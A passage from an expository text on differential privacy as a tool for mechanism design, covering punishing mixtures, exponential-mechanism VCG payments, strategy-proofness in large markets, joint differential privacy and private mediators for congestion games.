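Pai and Roth state the bound without the constant. For the retraining programmes and a million people, the bound is about 1% of the utility scale. The same method works without payments for any objective that no single report can change much. It fails for objectives such as the revenue from selling a single painting, because one bidder can raise the best possible revenue from nothing to the full price.

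### Two hospitals on a road

A city wants to build two hospitals along a road ten kilometres long, and residents report which of the eleven kilometre marks they live at. Each prefers a short trip, so let her utility be 1 minus a tenth of the distance to her hospital in kilometres. There are 11 × 11 = 121 ways to place the hospitals. The gap is 0.1. If a resident misreports her home by one kilometre, and the city builds hospitals at both her true mark and her reported one, it sends her to the one at her reported mark. She then travels one kilometre farther than if she had told the truth, which lowers her utility by 0.1.

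With ε = 0.0001, the condition requires q to be at least 0.0002 × 121/0.1, or about 0.24, so the city would have to place its hospitals blindly almost one time in four. If a million residents are spread evenly over the marks, the average trip is 1.36 kilometres with the best placement and 2.26 with a blind one. Mixing the private draw with blind placement gives about 1.70, much better than the guarantee, which allows up to 3.4 kilometres more than the best. The condition guarantees a reward for honesty equivalent to only two metres of expected travel, but that is enough because lying can't gain more than two metres in the private draw.

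A q of 0.24 is higher than necessary. The previous section showed that a liar can gain at most about ε/2 from an ε-private draw, so the 2ε in the condition is four times larger than necessary and a q of about 0.06 would do. The city also doesn't need all 121 placements to expose a liar. Roth (2014), in *Privacy as a Tool for Mechanism Design*, points out that only the placements with hospitals at the true and the reported marks matter. Nissim and colleagues need even fewer, because their blind draw uses just the ten placements with hospitals at neighbouring marks. At least one such pair lies between any true mark and any false one, and it sends the honest resident to the nearer hospital and the liar to one a kilometre farther away. The liar loses 0.1 in at least one blind draw in ten, so q only has to be 200ε, or 0.02, and the average trip falls to about 1.55 kilometres.

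For K facilities on a road with m steps, Nissim and colleagues prove a loss of at most

(6m/√n) · √ln(n(m+1)^K / (2m²)).

The number of placements, (m+1)^K, appears only inside the logarithm. With ten hospitals there are 26 billion placements, but ten of those placements are enough to punish every lie.

The method fails with one hospital, because everyone goes to the same place whatever they reported. A false report therefore never leads to a worse response, so γ is zero and no q is large enough for any positive ε. The city doesn't need privacy in this case, because it can build at the median of the reported marks. The median minimises total travel, and a resident who lies can only move it further from her home. But the difficulty arises wherever people share one outcome and have no response of their own, as in an election.

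The gap also vanishes if residents can report any point on the road, because a lie of a few centimetres adds only a few centimetres to a resident's trip. Nissim and colleagues then rule out only the larger lies, and show that an agent who avoids dominated strategies reports nearly the truth. Their bound on the loss is (32√(K+1)/n^(1/3)) · ln n. For two hospitals, this bound is longer than the whole road until the population passes about 1.6 billion.

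The mixture therefore requires enforcement and finite sets of types and outcomes. The city must also carry out a blind placement if it draws one, even though everyone would by then prefer the best placement. The hospitals' locations remain ε-private, but each resident's assignment depends on her own report. Chen and colleagues count this as a drawback of the method, which they say gives up differential privacy, restricts how people may use the outcome, or both.

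Other mechanisms can use the same method. *Mechanism Design and Strong Truthfulness* (Giannakopoulos) describes mechanisms that punish liars and can be built into larger ones to make them more truthful.

### Charging for influence

Payments remove the need to restrict what people do afterwards. The classic scheme, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, picks the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the amount by which her presence reduces the others' total reported value. If Ann would pay $10 for a print and outbids Cy, who would pay $6, she pays $6 because that is the value the others lose.

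Ann's payoff under VCG is her own value for the outcome, plus the others' reported value for it, minus what the others could have had without her. She can't affect the last term. If she is honest, the mechanism maximises the sum of the first two, so no lie can make her better off.

The exponential mechanism doesn't pick the outcome with the highest total value, so ordinary VCG payments do not fit it. In *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare*, Huang and Kannan identified what it does maximise. Let W(o) be the total reported value of outcome o, where each agent's value lies between 0 and 1, and let D be any way of drawing an outcome at random. The entropy of D,

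H(D) = Σ D(o) · ln(1/D(o)),

measures how unpredictable the draw is. It is zero when one outcome is certain, and it reaches its maximum, ln|O|, when all outcomes are equally likely. The exponential mechanism is the draw that maximises the expected total value plus (2/ε) · H(D).

Roth (2014), in *Privacy as a Desideratum*, gives a short proof. Multiply the objective by ε/2 and collect the terms:

(ε/2) · E[W] + H(D) = Σ D(o) · ln(e^(εW(o)/2) / D(o)) ≤ ln Σ e^(εW(o)/2).

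The inequality holds because the logarithm is concave, so an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. The two sides are equal when the ratio e^(εW(o)/2)/D(o) is the same for every outcome, so D(o) is proportional to e^(εW(o)/2), which is the exponential mechanism. Physicists know the result in another form, in which the states of a gas follow the distribution that minimises energy minus temperature times entropy. A high temperature corresponds to a small ε.

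The formula also gives the average loss used for the punishing mixture. Choosing the best outcome with certainty has zero entropy, and the exponential mechanism scores at least as well. Since entropy is at most ln|O|, the mechanism's expected total value is at most (2/ε) · ln|O| below the best.

VCG payments now work if the mechanism counts the entropy term as part of the others' welfare. Pai and Roth suggest imagining this term as the welfare of an extra player who cares only about randomness. Each agent pays the maximum that the others' welfare plus (2/ε) times entropy could reach without her, minus the value of that sum when she takes part. Her payoff is again the quantity that the mechanism maximises, minus a term she can't affect, so honesty is exactly dominant for any ε. As ε grows, the entropy term shrinks and the mechanism approaches ordinary VCG.

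Suppose a town is choosing between a library and a park, each resident values each option at between $0 and $100, and ε = 0.1. The other residents' reports total $50,000 for the library and $49,950 for the park. Ann values the park at $40 and the library at $0.

| Ann's report for the park | Chance of the park | Payment | Ann's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 49.4% | $0 | $19.75 |
| $40 (honest) | 49.9% | $0.10 | $19.85 |
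| $100 | 50.6% | $0.63 | $19.63 |

Without payments, she would gain 30 cents by exaggerating, but with them she would lose 22 cents. If she reports honestly, she pays 25 cents for lowering the others' expected value by that amount, minus a 15-cent credit for the randomness she adds by bringing the odds closer to even. Payments therefore make honesty the better choice, although its advantage is still small compared with the $40 at stake.

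Ann pays her ten cents even if the town builds the library. Huang and Kannan guarantee that an honest agent is no worse off on average, but no useful private mechanism can guarantee this for every random draw. Privacy requires that an event with probability zero still have probability zero after one person's report changes. So if someone who values nothing never pays, nobody else ever pays either.

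The payments can themselves reveal what others reported, so Huang and Kannan add Laplace noise to them. The noise averages zero, so it doesn't change the best report for a risk-neutral agent. They assume only that one report can move another person's payment by at most the full range of values, which is $100 here. At ε = 0.1, the noise then averages $1,000 in size on a ten-cent charge, and n times that if the town publishes all the payments. Much less noise is enough for payments that only the payer sees, because an honest agent never pays more than her report gains her, and privacy limits that gain to about ε/2 times the range, or $5. Noise of about $50 is therefore enough, though that is still far larger than the ten-cent charge.

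If payments already make honesty exactly optimal, the remaining use of differential privacy is to guard against incentives the designer left out. Roth shows that with privacy, honesty stays approximately optimal even for agents who also care about a future event that depends on today's outcome, such as a negotiation with another buyer.

The payment method works only when the objective is total value, and it requires money, which rules it out for many public decisions. The designer must also sample from the whole set of outcomes and sum over it. The sum is easy when choosing three hospital sites from a hundred, which gives 161,700 outcomes. If each citizen's value is at most 1 and ε = 0.01, the total value is within about 3,000 of the best at least 95% of the time. That is a small loss for a million citizens who care about the choice. For large combinations of projects, computing the payments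 can be as hard as computing ordinary VCG, which is intractable in general.

Payments can't recover the welfare lost to privacy. Huang and Kannan consider assigning n different items to n agents, one each, when the whole allocation is public. Suppose each agent wants only one item, chosen at random. If a mechanism's total value is within n/10 of the best possible, then for some agent and item it must be at least n − 1 times as likely to give her the item when she wants it as when she doesn't. Privacy limits this ratio to e^ε, so ε must be at least ln(n − 1). For a thousand agents that is 6.9, which allows a single report to make an outcome almost a thousand times as likely.

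## Is a large market enough without differential privacy?

Economists could explain honesty in large markets three decades before McSherry and Talwar's paper. One buyer among thousands can hardly move the price, so she has little to gain from misreporting how much she wants at each price. This argument needs no random noise, and it covers many markets that people already use. It fails when a single report can sharply change a mechanism's outcome, which can happen in a market of any size.

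### Taking prices as given

In an exchange economy, people bring goods to a market, announce how much they would trade at each price, and trade at the price that balances supply and demand. Suppose ten apple growers each bring ten apples, ten bakers each bring ten loaves, and everyone's utility is √(apples × loaves). If everyone is honest, each grower sells five apples for five loaves and has a utility of 5. A baker with these preferences spends five loaves on apples at any price, so a grower who offers fewer than five apples pushes the price up. Her best offer is 4.75 apples, which raises her utility by about 0.13%. With two growers and two bakers, she would offer 3.66 apples and gain 3.5%. With a hundred of each, she would gain about 0.001%.

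A grower's gain from holding back apples falls with the square of the number of traders. Her honest offer is already the best trade at the going price, so if she holds back a small amount δ, she loses only in proportion to δ². She gains from the higher price in proportion to δ divided by the number of growers. As the market grows, each apple she holds back raises the price less, so she also holds back fewer apples.

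Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, proved that a consumer's gain from such manipulation goes to zero if the economy grows by replication, with every type of trader multiplying equally, as in the example. The gain also goes to zero if the economy approaches a limiting economy at which market-clearing prices vary continuously, so that a small change in the traders cannot make prices jump. Johansen (1977), in *Price-Taking Behavior*, compared this justification for price-taking with others and considered them complementary.

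Replication also removes the software seller's near-tie, where the two prices' revenues differed by only $4. In a market three times as large with the same proportions, the gap is $12, and no single Ann can close it. But a real market may not grow by exact copying, and one of that size with a few more Bobs can also have a $4 gap.

### How many people can be pivotal?

When people vote or decide whether to pay for a bridge, there is no price for them to influence, but each person may still affect the result. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (2000), in *Pivotal players and the characterization of influence*, define a player's influence as the largest difference her action can make to the expected value of a collective outcome, and call her α-pivotal if her influence exceeds α. They proved a limit on the number of α-pivotal players that holds for every mechanism and doesn't depend on the size of the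 population.

Gradwohl, Reingold and colleagues (2008), in *The Player's Effect*, give a short proof for a simple case. Each player chooses one of two options by a fair coin flip, and a function f turns all the choices into a number between −1 and 1. A player's effect is the difference between the average of f when she picks one option and its average when she picks the other. Suppose k players have an effect above α. For each of them, let bᵢ be 1 if she picks the option that raises f on average and −1 otherwise. The average of bᵢ · f is half her effect, so it exceeds α/2. Adding up over the k players gives

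kα/2 < E[(b₁ + … + bₖ) · f] ≤ E|b₁ + … + bₖ| ≤ √k.

The middle step holds because f is always between −1 and 1. The last step holds because independent coin flips mostly cancel out, so their sum is typically no larger than √k. Therefore k < 4/α². With α = 0.1, fewer than 400 people can be pivotal, whether the population is a thousand or a hundred million. Majority voting comes close to this limit. If about 250 people vote and everybody else is ignored, each voter has an effect of 0.1.

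The cancellation only requires that any two players' choices are independent, and Gradwohl and colleagues extend the bound to this weaker condition and to more than two options. Becker reaches similar bounds in *On the Number of alpha-Pivotal Players* by splitting up the variance of the outcome. The bound fails without independence because, if everybody always votes the same way, each vote reveals the whole result and all n players count as pivotal.

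These theorems explain why most people in a large group can ignore their effect on the collective outcome and look after their immediate interests. But they allow for 400 people who can't, and they measure influence before anyone knows what the others will do. Suppose a committee adopts a proposal if the number of votes in favour is odd. When every vote is a fair coin flip, each member's effect is zero, because the chance of adoption is one half however she votes. Yet any member who learns the other votes can decide the result, so the rule isn't differentially private for any ε.

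### Truthfulness in the large

Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turned the idea of price-taking into a standard for mechanisms in general. "Strategy-proof" is the economists' word for truthful. Let φₙ(t, m) be the lottery over results that an agent faces when she reports type t and the other n − 1 reports are independent draws from a distribution m. A mechanism is strategy-proof in the large, or SP-L, if for every m that gives each type a positive probability, and for every η > 0, there is a market size n₀ such that

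u_t(φₙ(t, m)) ≥ u_t(φₙ(t′, m)) − η

for all n ≥ n₀ and all types t and t′. Here u_t is the expected utility of an agent whose true type is t. She may hold any belief m about the others, right or wrong, but she doesn't know their actual reports.

Suppose a government sells 2,000 bonds to 1,000 bidders, each of whom names a price and a number of bonds. In a uniform-price auction, all winners pay the highest price at which bidders want at least 2,000 bonds. If every other bidder asks for two bonds at $100, a bidder who does the same pays $100 each. If she asks for only one, total demand is 1,999, so the price drops to zero and she gets her bond free. A bidder can gain this way in a market of any size, so the auction isn't approximately truthful in the worst case. But it is SP-L. When the other requests are random draws, total demand from n bidders varies on the order of √n, and the chance that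 one bond decides the price tends to zero as n grows. In the limit, she can't affect the price she pays, so her best request is her true one.

A pay-as-bid auction allocates the bonds the same way but charges each winner her own bid. If bonds are worth $100 each to a bidder and she expects the clearing price to be $70, an honest bid costs her $100 per bond, while a bid of $71 gets her the same bonds for $71 each. The pay-as-bid auction fails the SP-L test because the $29 saving doesn't shrink as the market grows, and she needs only a rough idea of the clearing price to get it.

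Azevedo and Budish prove that an anonymous mechanism (one that treats agents with the same report alike) is SP-L if it is envy-free, meaning that no agent would rather have another's result. An agent who copies another agent's report changes two things. She gets that agent's result instead of her own, which she can't prefer because the mechanism is envy-free. She also shifts the distribution of reports by one, which matters less as the market grows because the distribution is already random. Her possible gain shrinks at almost 1/√n, where n is the number of agents. If envy arises only from a tie-breaking lottery, as when people choose in random order, the proof gives a slower rate of about 1/n^(1/4).

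The standard matches what Azevedo and Budish found in the empirical literature. Bidders shade their bids considerably in pay-as-bid auctions for government debt, but negligibly in uniform-price ones, even with as few as 13 bidders. All the mechanisms for which Azevedo and Budish found evidence of harmful misreporting in large markets fail SP-L. The Wharton School adopted a mechanism that is SP-L, but not exactly truthful, for assigning courses to about 1,600 students. Wharton told students in its training manual, "You cannot influence the clearing price."

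### What a designer loses by requiring it

Some mechanisms that fail SP-L produce good results when everyone plays well. In a simplified version of the Boston mechanism for school choice, each student names one school. A school with too many applicants draws lots, and the losers get no place. Suppose a popular school has room for a fifth of the students and two-fifths apply. A student whose utility is 1 for this school and 0.6 for a school with spare places has an expected utility of 0.5 if she names the popular school, so she should name the other one. She has to guess how many others will apply in order to play well, but the scarce places do tend to go to the students who want them most.

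Azevedo and Budish keep this benefit and remove the guesswork. Students report their utilities for all the schools. The mechanism treats the reported mix of utilities as the true distribution, calculates the equilibrium admission odds, and applies to a school on each student's behalf. The student above would report 1 and 0.6, and the mechanism would choose the school with spare places for her. In a large market she can't affect the odds, so she can't gain by reporting false utilities.

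Azevedo and Budish's theorem covers any rule for outcomes that some mechanism achieves in a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is best given a shared belief about types. If the outcomes vary continuously with beliefs and reports, an SP-L mechanism achieves approximately the same outcomes in a large market. Requiring SP-L then sacrifices almost nothing compared with relying on the equilibrium, but the theorem does not show that the result is close to the best conceivable outcome. Continuity is a real restriction, because the price in an auction can jump after a small change in bids. They have a weaker version for rules whose jumps are isolated, and they leave open whether requiring SP-L leads to worse outcomes in the remaining cases.

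### Small effects on payoffs, large effects on the plan

In a λ-large game, a player can change any other player's payoff by at most λ by changing her action. This condition limits only the effect of actions. For example, if one more car adds at most σ to the delay on any of m roads, a driver who changes her whole route changes another driver's total delay by at most mσ.

This is no protection once a mechanism uses the reports to choose among equilibria. In the game of weekend trips, with 501 mountain types and 500 beach types, one mountain type's lie moved everyone to the mountains and doubled her payoff to 10, although λ is only 10/n. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2013) point out in *Mechanism Design in Large Games* that if the mechanism can verify types but people may decline to take part, she can gain as much by declining. The mechanism then counts 500 of each type and sends the others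 to the mountains, because beach types are no longer in the minority. She goes there too and gets 10.

The instability can arise without that game's perverse rule. A correlated equilibrium is a joint plan in which each player does best to follow her own instruction, and finding the best one is a linear programming problem. The best solution of a linear programme is often a corner of the set of allowed solutions, and a tiny change in the objective or the constraints can move it to a distant corner. One report can therefore lead the mechanism to an equilibrium of the wrong game or to a different equilibrium of the right one.

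The rule for weekend trips nevertheless passes the SP-L test. Everyone goes to the same place, so nobody envies anybody. If the other 1,000 people's types are fair coin flips, the chance that they split exactly evenly is 2.5%, and a lie gains 0.13 on average. With a million others, a lie gains 0.004 on average. If each person is instead a mountain type with probability 60%, the chance of an even split among 1,000 is about three in a hundred billion. Azevedo and Budish acknowledge that any anonymous mechanism with a single outcome for everyone is trivially SP-L because nobody can envy anyone else, and they suggest a stricter version that excludes voting and public projects. It requires each type to do strictly worse with at least one false report, for some distribution of the others' reports, however large the market.

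Differential privacy deals with the near-tie. Suppose the mechanism adds Laplace noise with ε = 0.1 to the number of beach types and sends everyone to the beach if the result is below 500.5. Following the instruction is still an equilibrium because everyone else is going to the same place. The table shows how much one mountain type can gain by claiming to prefer the beach.

| Mountain types | Beach types | Gain, exact count | Gain, noisy count | Chance that noise reverses the decision |
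|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 500 | 5 | 0.24 | 48% |
| 511 | 490 | 0 | 0.09 | 17% |
| 551 | 450 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.3% |
| 601 | 400 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.002% |

The noise removes most of the gain from lying in the near-tie, but it also makes the decision there almost random. In the other rows it does slight harm by creating a small reason to lie where there was none.

This works because one public instruction is enough for everyone. Drivers, however, need different routes, and a route that suits Alice has to depend heavily on where she is going. The mediators that Kearns and colleagues designed therefore limit only her influence on the advice others receive.

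### Which guarantee, for which market?

The two approaches differ most in what they assume an agent knows. SP-L protects against an agent who knows roughly how the others will report, even one who is unsure which of several distributions is right, because honesty is nearly optimal against each of them. It doesn't protect against an agent who has seen the other reports. In the weekend game, someone with a reliable poll showing a split of 500 to 500 gains 5 by misreporting, even though the average gain was 0.13. Differential privacy protects even against agents who know everything except the mechanism's random choices. Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015) stress in *Robust Mediators in Large Games* that their results don't assume a distribution of types or replication.

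The market size n₀ that SP-L requires also depends on the distribution m. Suppose 999 bidders each ask for two bonds at $100 with probability 99.99%, and for something else otherwise. This distribution gives every possible request some probability, as the definition requires, but there is still a 90% chance that all 999 make the same request and that the last bidder can bring the price down to zero. The law of large numbers doesn't help until the market is far larger than 10,000 bidders. Azevedo and Budish admit that theory can rarely tell a designer whether 1,000 participants is large. One exception they mention is a type of two-sided auction in which six buyers and six sellers are enough to bring efficiency within 1% of the ideal.

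A differentially private mechanism limits what an agent can gain by misreporting, and the limit is the same with three agents as with three million, so the designer has no n₀ to find. A useful level of accuracy still requires enough agents, but the designer can calculate how many without knowing the distribution of types.

For groups, the older theory gives a less direct guarantee. A group is (p, α)-pivotal if its members' reports shift the expected outcome by more than α with probability above p. Gradwohl and colleagues prove that, if any 2m players' signals are independent, one can set aside at most 8m/(pα²) players so that no group of up to m of the rest is pivotal. With m = 10 and p = α = 0.1, that means setting aside up to 80,000 people, so the result is useful for a country but not for a town. Differential privacy's limit of kε on what each of k colluding agents can gain covers every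 agent and doesn't require independence. In the weekend game with 511 mountain types and 490 beach types, eleven mountain types who lie together gain 5 each under the exact count and 1.75 each under the noisy one.

The large-market approach has the advantage when a good mechanism already exists. A uniform-price auction sells exactly the bonds on offer, but adding noise to the price could leave bidders wanting more bonds than the government has, or leave some bonds unsold. Almost all the mechanisms that Azevedo and Budish classify as SP-L would fail a worst-case standard, including the uniform-price auction and deferred acceptance, the algorithm that matches young doctors to hospitals. Insisting on worst-case protection would mean giving up or modifying rules that have worked well in practice, to guard against near-ties that participants can rarely foresee.

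Unlike privacy alone, these rules also reward honesty, because a bidder who takes the price as given does worse by asking for the wrong number of bonds. Adding noise makes most sense when the mechanism itself creates the jump, for example by selecting one equilibrium for a whole population, and when agents may know enough about each other to predict the jump.

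## How can each agent get personal advice and still have little influence on others?

Ordinary differential privacy is too strict for a navigation service, which has to send each driver a route to her own destination. Suppose there are 100 possible destinations and the full list of routes is differentially private with ε = 0.1. For each destination, a driver named Alice has at most e^0.1 times the chance of getting a route there when she asks for it as when she asks for the airport. When she asks for the airport, her chances of getting a route to each of the 100 destinations add up to at most 1. So, averaged over the destinations, she gets a route to the place she asked for at most 1.1% of the time.

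Roth (2014) concludes in *Private Equilibrium Computation Yields Truthful Mediators (Part 1)* that private advice can be best for an agent only if what is best for her hardly depends on her type. The same obstacle arises outside games. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) study aid payments in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, where under ordinary differential privacy a person's chance of aid could depend only slightly on how poor she is.

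A designer who wants honest reports can let Alice's report change her own route. The harder problem is that her report might also change everyone else's. *Mechanism Design in Large Games*, by Kearns and colleagues, introduced a definition that limits only the effect on others.

### Joint differential privacy

Let a mechanism M take in the reports t of all n agents and send each agent a separate result. Write M(t)₋ᵢ for the results of everyone except agent i. The mechanism is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private if, for every agent i, all reports t and t′ that differ only in i's report, and every set S of combinations of results for the other n − 1 agents,

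Pr[M(t)₋ᵢ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(t′)₋ᵢ ∈ S] + δ.

This is the ordinary definition with agent i's own result left out, so her report may change that result completely.

The condition covers the other agents' results together, which is stronger than covering each one separately. Suppose Alice can report that she is driving to the airport or to the beach. The service tosses a fair coin to send Bob north or south. It then sends Cy the same way as Bob if Alice reports the airport, and the opposite way if she reports the beach. Bob and Cy are each equally likely to go north or south whatever Alice reports. But they share a road exactly when she reports the airport, so the service isn't jointly private for any ε. Alice also has a reason to lie, because her report decides whether Bob and Cy crowd onto one road or spread out over two.

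Joint privacy also ensures that if Alice keeps her own route secret, the other drivers learn little about where she is going, even if they pool all their routes.

### The billboard lemma

Many jointly private mechanisms work like a billboard. The mechanism computes one signal that is differentially private in the ordinary sense, such as a noisy forecast of traffic on every road. Each agent's result depends only on that signal and her own report. For example, a phone could use the forecast to choose the fastest route to its owner's destination. The mechanism doesn't have to display the signal, since it can do the same calculation for each agent and send her only the result.

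Let B be an (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism that produces a signal s, and let M send each agent j the result θ(tⱼ, s). By the billboard lemma, M is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private.

For the proof, fix the reports of everyone except Alice, who is agent i. The results of the others now depend only on s. For any set S of combinations of their results, let S* be the set of signals that lead to a combination in S. Alice's report has no effect on which signals belong to S*, because no other agent's result uses it. Therefore

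Pr[M(t)₋ᵢ ∈ S] = Pr[B(t) ∈ S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[B(t′) ∈ S*] + δ = e^ε · Pr[M(t′)₋ᵢ ∈ S] + δ.

Rogers and Roth (2013) proved this in *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* but did not name it. Cummings, Kearns and colleagues (2018) credit the lemma, in *Privacy and Truthful Equilibrium Selection for Aggregative Games*, to work by Justin Hsu and colleagues on allocating goods, where the signal is a list of prices.

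Jacobsen and Kohli's signal is a single number, a welfare cutoff. The administrator makes a noisy estimate of how many people fall below each level of welfare and sets the cutoff low enough that payments will very probably stay within budget. The administrator then tells each person only whether she is below the cutoff.

### Joint privacy without honesty

Suppose the administrator took people's word for how poor they are. Anyone above the cutoff could understate her welfare and collect the money. Her lie would barely move the cutoff, so the scheme would still be jointly private, and she would gain the whole payment. (Jacobsen and Kohli avoid this problem by assuming that the administrator can observe or measure welfare.)

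Ordinary privacy would keep this lie from helping the liar because it limits a report's effect on every result, including the liar's own. Joint privacy doesn't limit a report's effect on the reporting agent's own result, so the designer must find another way to make sure that an honest agent gets the best result for her. Kearns and colleagues do this with a mechanism that computes an equilibrium, in which each player's suggested action is her best reply to the others' actions.

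Their mechanisms are mediators, which collect reports and suggest actions but cannot make payments or enforce anything. Rogers and Roth compare theirs to a GPS device. A driver can leave the device off, enter a false destination, ignore the route, or use it to guess what other drivers will do. In *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, Kearns and colleagues call a mediator weak if players can do all of these things. With a strong mediator, players can still opt out or ignore the advice, but those who take part can't lie because the mediator can verify their types. For example, an organ exchange may be able to test blood types, and a firm that misleads a financial exchange may face legal penalties.

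A mediator is useful when players know little about each other. If delays rise in proportion to traffic and all drivers know each other's destinations, the total delay in any equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible. Rogers and Roth cite a result by Tim Roughgarden that there is no such limit when drivers know only the probabilities of different destinations and those destinations are correlated. A mediator that knows everyone's destination can pick an equilibrium for the actual destinations. But even in a λ-large game, one report can switch the mediator to a different equilibrium, as in the weekend game.

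### Why a private equilibrium rewards honesty

Call a player well-behaved if she reports her true type and follows the advice. Kearns and colleagues prove the following theorem for weak mediators. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and U, the mediator is (ε, δ)-jointly private, and with probability at least 1 − β it suggests an η-approximate Nash equilibrium of the game defined by the reports. This means that no player could gain more than η by changing her action alone. Then, if everyone else is well-behaved, no player can gain more than

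η + U(ε + β + δ)

by misbehaving in any way.

To prove this, let a₋ᵢ be the actions suggested to everyone except Alice, and let v(a₋ᵢ) be the payoff she would get if she saw them all and chose her best reply. Let t be the reports when she is honest and t′ the reports when she lies or opts out.

When she is honest and the mediator succeeds, her payoff is at least v(a₋ᵢ) − η. When it fails, she loses at most U compared with her best reply, and this happens with probability at most β. Her average payoff from good behaviour is therefore at least

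E[v(M(t)₋ᵢ)] − η − Uβ.

The value of v depends only on the other players' actions, and joint privacy limits how much her report can change them. By the argument for ordinary privacy, applied to a payoff between 0 and U,

E[v(M(t)₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[v(M(t′)₋ᵢ)] − U(ε + δ).

Finally, whatever Alice does after misreporting, she can't do better than her best reply to the others' actions, so E[v(M(t′)₋ᵢ)] is at least her average payoff from misbehaving. Combining the three steps gives the bound.

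For commuters whose best and worst journeys differ by an hour, U is 60 minutes. If η is one minute, ε = 0.01 and β = δ = 0.001, a driver can save at most about 1 minute and 43 seconds by misbehaving.

Good behaviour is therefore an approximate ex-post equilibrium. This is weaker than the approximate dominance that ordinary differential privacy provides, because advice to avoid the bridge is good only if the drivers whom the mediator sent over the bridge actually cross it.

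The theorem holds for games of any size and does not use λ. The game needs to be large only so that an algorithm can find an equilibrium that is both accurate and private.

### Lying to learn what others will do

For strong mediators, the same bound holds under a weaker condition. The mediator may suggest a correlated equilibrium, where a player's advice need only be best for her given what it reveals about the others. Alice can't lie to a strong mediator, so she can only disregard its advice or opt out. By the definition of the equilibrium, disregarding the advice gains her at most η over following it. If she opts out, she must choose an action without advice. That action would have gained her at most η if she had taken part, and joint privacy limits how much the others' actions change when she leaves.

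Kearns and colleagues use an example to show that a correlated equilibrium is not enough when players can lie. Dan doesn't care whether he goes to the beach or the mountains. Eve gets a payoff of ½ for going to the beach. She gets another 1 for ending up in the same place as Dan if she is sociable, or for avoiding him if she is antisocial. The mediator tosses a coin to decide where to send Dan, then sends Eve to the beach if she reports that she is sociable and wherever Dan isn't if she reports that she is antisocial.

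The mediator sends Dan to the beach or the mountains with equal probability whatever Eve reports, so it is jointly private with ε = 0. Its advice is also an exact correlated equilibrium. A sociable Eve who goes to the beach gets ½ for being there and 1 if she finds Dan, which happens half the time, so she earns 1 on average. Going to the mountains would earn her only ½. But she does better by claiming to be antisocial. The mediator then sends her wherever Dan isn't going, so she can do the opposite of its advice and always find him. Since he is at the beach half the time, she earns 1 + ¼ = 5/4 on average.

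Adding more players doesn't remove the problem. If a large odd number of people like Dan each toss a coin and Eve wants to be with the majority, she gains just as much from the same lie.

The proof for weak mediators fails here because it compares the payoff from honesty with v, the payoff of someone who can see everyone else's action. A sociable Eve who could see the others' actions would earn 5/4, but she earns only 1 by being honest. When a mediator suggests an approximate Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises, honest players already earn nearly as much as if they could see everyone's actions, so no one has much reason to lie to get information.

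### Best responses to noisy counters

The first weak mediator, by Rogers and Roth, is for congestion games, such as traffic. There are m roads, and each has a cost between 0 and 1 that depends only on how many drivers use it. A driver's cost is the sum of the costs of the roads on her route.

Without privacy, the mediator can find an equilibrium by starting each driver on some route and then going through the drivers repeatedly, moving each one to her best route if that cuts her delay by at least α. To see that this process ends, let Φ be the sum over all roads of ℓ(1) + ℓ(2) + … + ℓ(y), where y is the number of drivers on the road and ℓ(k) is the delay each driver faces when k drivers use it. When a driver leaves a road, its sum loses the last term, which is the delay she had there. When she joins a road, its sum gains the delay she will have there. Each move therefore lowers Φ by exactly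 what the driver saves. Since Φ starts at no more than mn and can't fall below zero, the process stops after at most mn/α moves. At that point, no driver can save as much as α by changing her route.

This procedure uses only the number of cars on each road from other drivers. The mediator can therefore keep noisy counts and treat their full history as the billboard. A driver's destination and that history determine every move the mediator makes for her, and so her final route. If the history is differentially private, the routes are jointly private by the billboard lemma.

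The noise has to hide every move a driver makes, so how often she moves matters. Right after a move, her route is nearly the best one for her. Each time another driver moves, the amount she could save by switching grows by at most λ, so she won't move again until others have made roughly α/(2λ) moves. With noisy counts, all the drivers together make at most 2mn/α moves, so no driver makes more than about 4mnλ/α². If λ is 1/n, this limit is 4m/α², however many drivers there are. The algorithm stops and reports failure if any driver exceeds the limit, which happens only if the noise is unusually large. Since a failure could reveal something about a driver, its probability β also serves as δ in the privacy guarantee.

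The mediator also needs an accurate way to keep a private count that changes over time. Suppose a million cars arrive or leave one after another, one driver can change a single entry by 1, and ε = 1. If the counter published every running total with separate noise, one entry could affect a million totals, so the noise would have to be on the scale of a million. If it added noise to each entry and then summed them, the typical error would reach about 1,400. The binary counter, which Roth describes in the lecture notes, adds noise to blocks of entries whose lengths are powers of two. After 13 entries, for example, the count is the sum of a block of 8, a block of 4 and a single entry. With a million entries, each count uses at most 20 blocks and each entry appears in at most 20, so the typical error stays below about 130.

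The mediator can't set α too low, because it would then move drivers to escape differences that are only noise. A lower α also lets each driver move more often, which requires more noise. With the number of roads fixed and λ proportional to 1/n, the error in the costs is proportional to 1/(nεα²), apart from logarithms. Since α must be larger than this error, the smallest usable α is proportional to 1/(nε)^(1/3). The bound on the gain from misbehaving adds a term proportional to ε, and the two are in balance when ε is proportional to n^(−1/4). Kearns and colleagues obtain

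m^(3/4) / n^(1/4),

up to logarithms, when λ is 1/n. The bound tends to zero, but it takes sixteen times as many drivers to halve it. The constants in the proof are also large. With ten roads and a billion drivers, each of whom raises the cost of a road by at most a billionth, a driver could still gain about 4 on a scale from 0 to 10.

### Noisy learning for any large game

Many large games have no counterpart to Φ, so best responses can cycle. For these games, Kearns and colleagues built a strong mediator from learning algorithms. Suppose a player looks back over many rounds of play and considers a rule such as "whenever I went to the beach, I should have gone to the mountains". Her swap regret is the most she could have gained per round by following a rule of this kind. Some learning algorithms make swap regret shrink towards zero as the number of rounds T grows, whatever the other players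 do.

The mediator simulates T rounds in which every player uses such an algorithm. It then picks one round at random and draws each player's advice from the probabilities she used in that round. Swap regret measures how much a player could gain by systematically departing from this advice, so if everyone's swap regret is at most η, the advice is an η-approximate correlated equilibrium.

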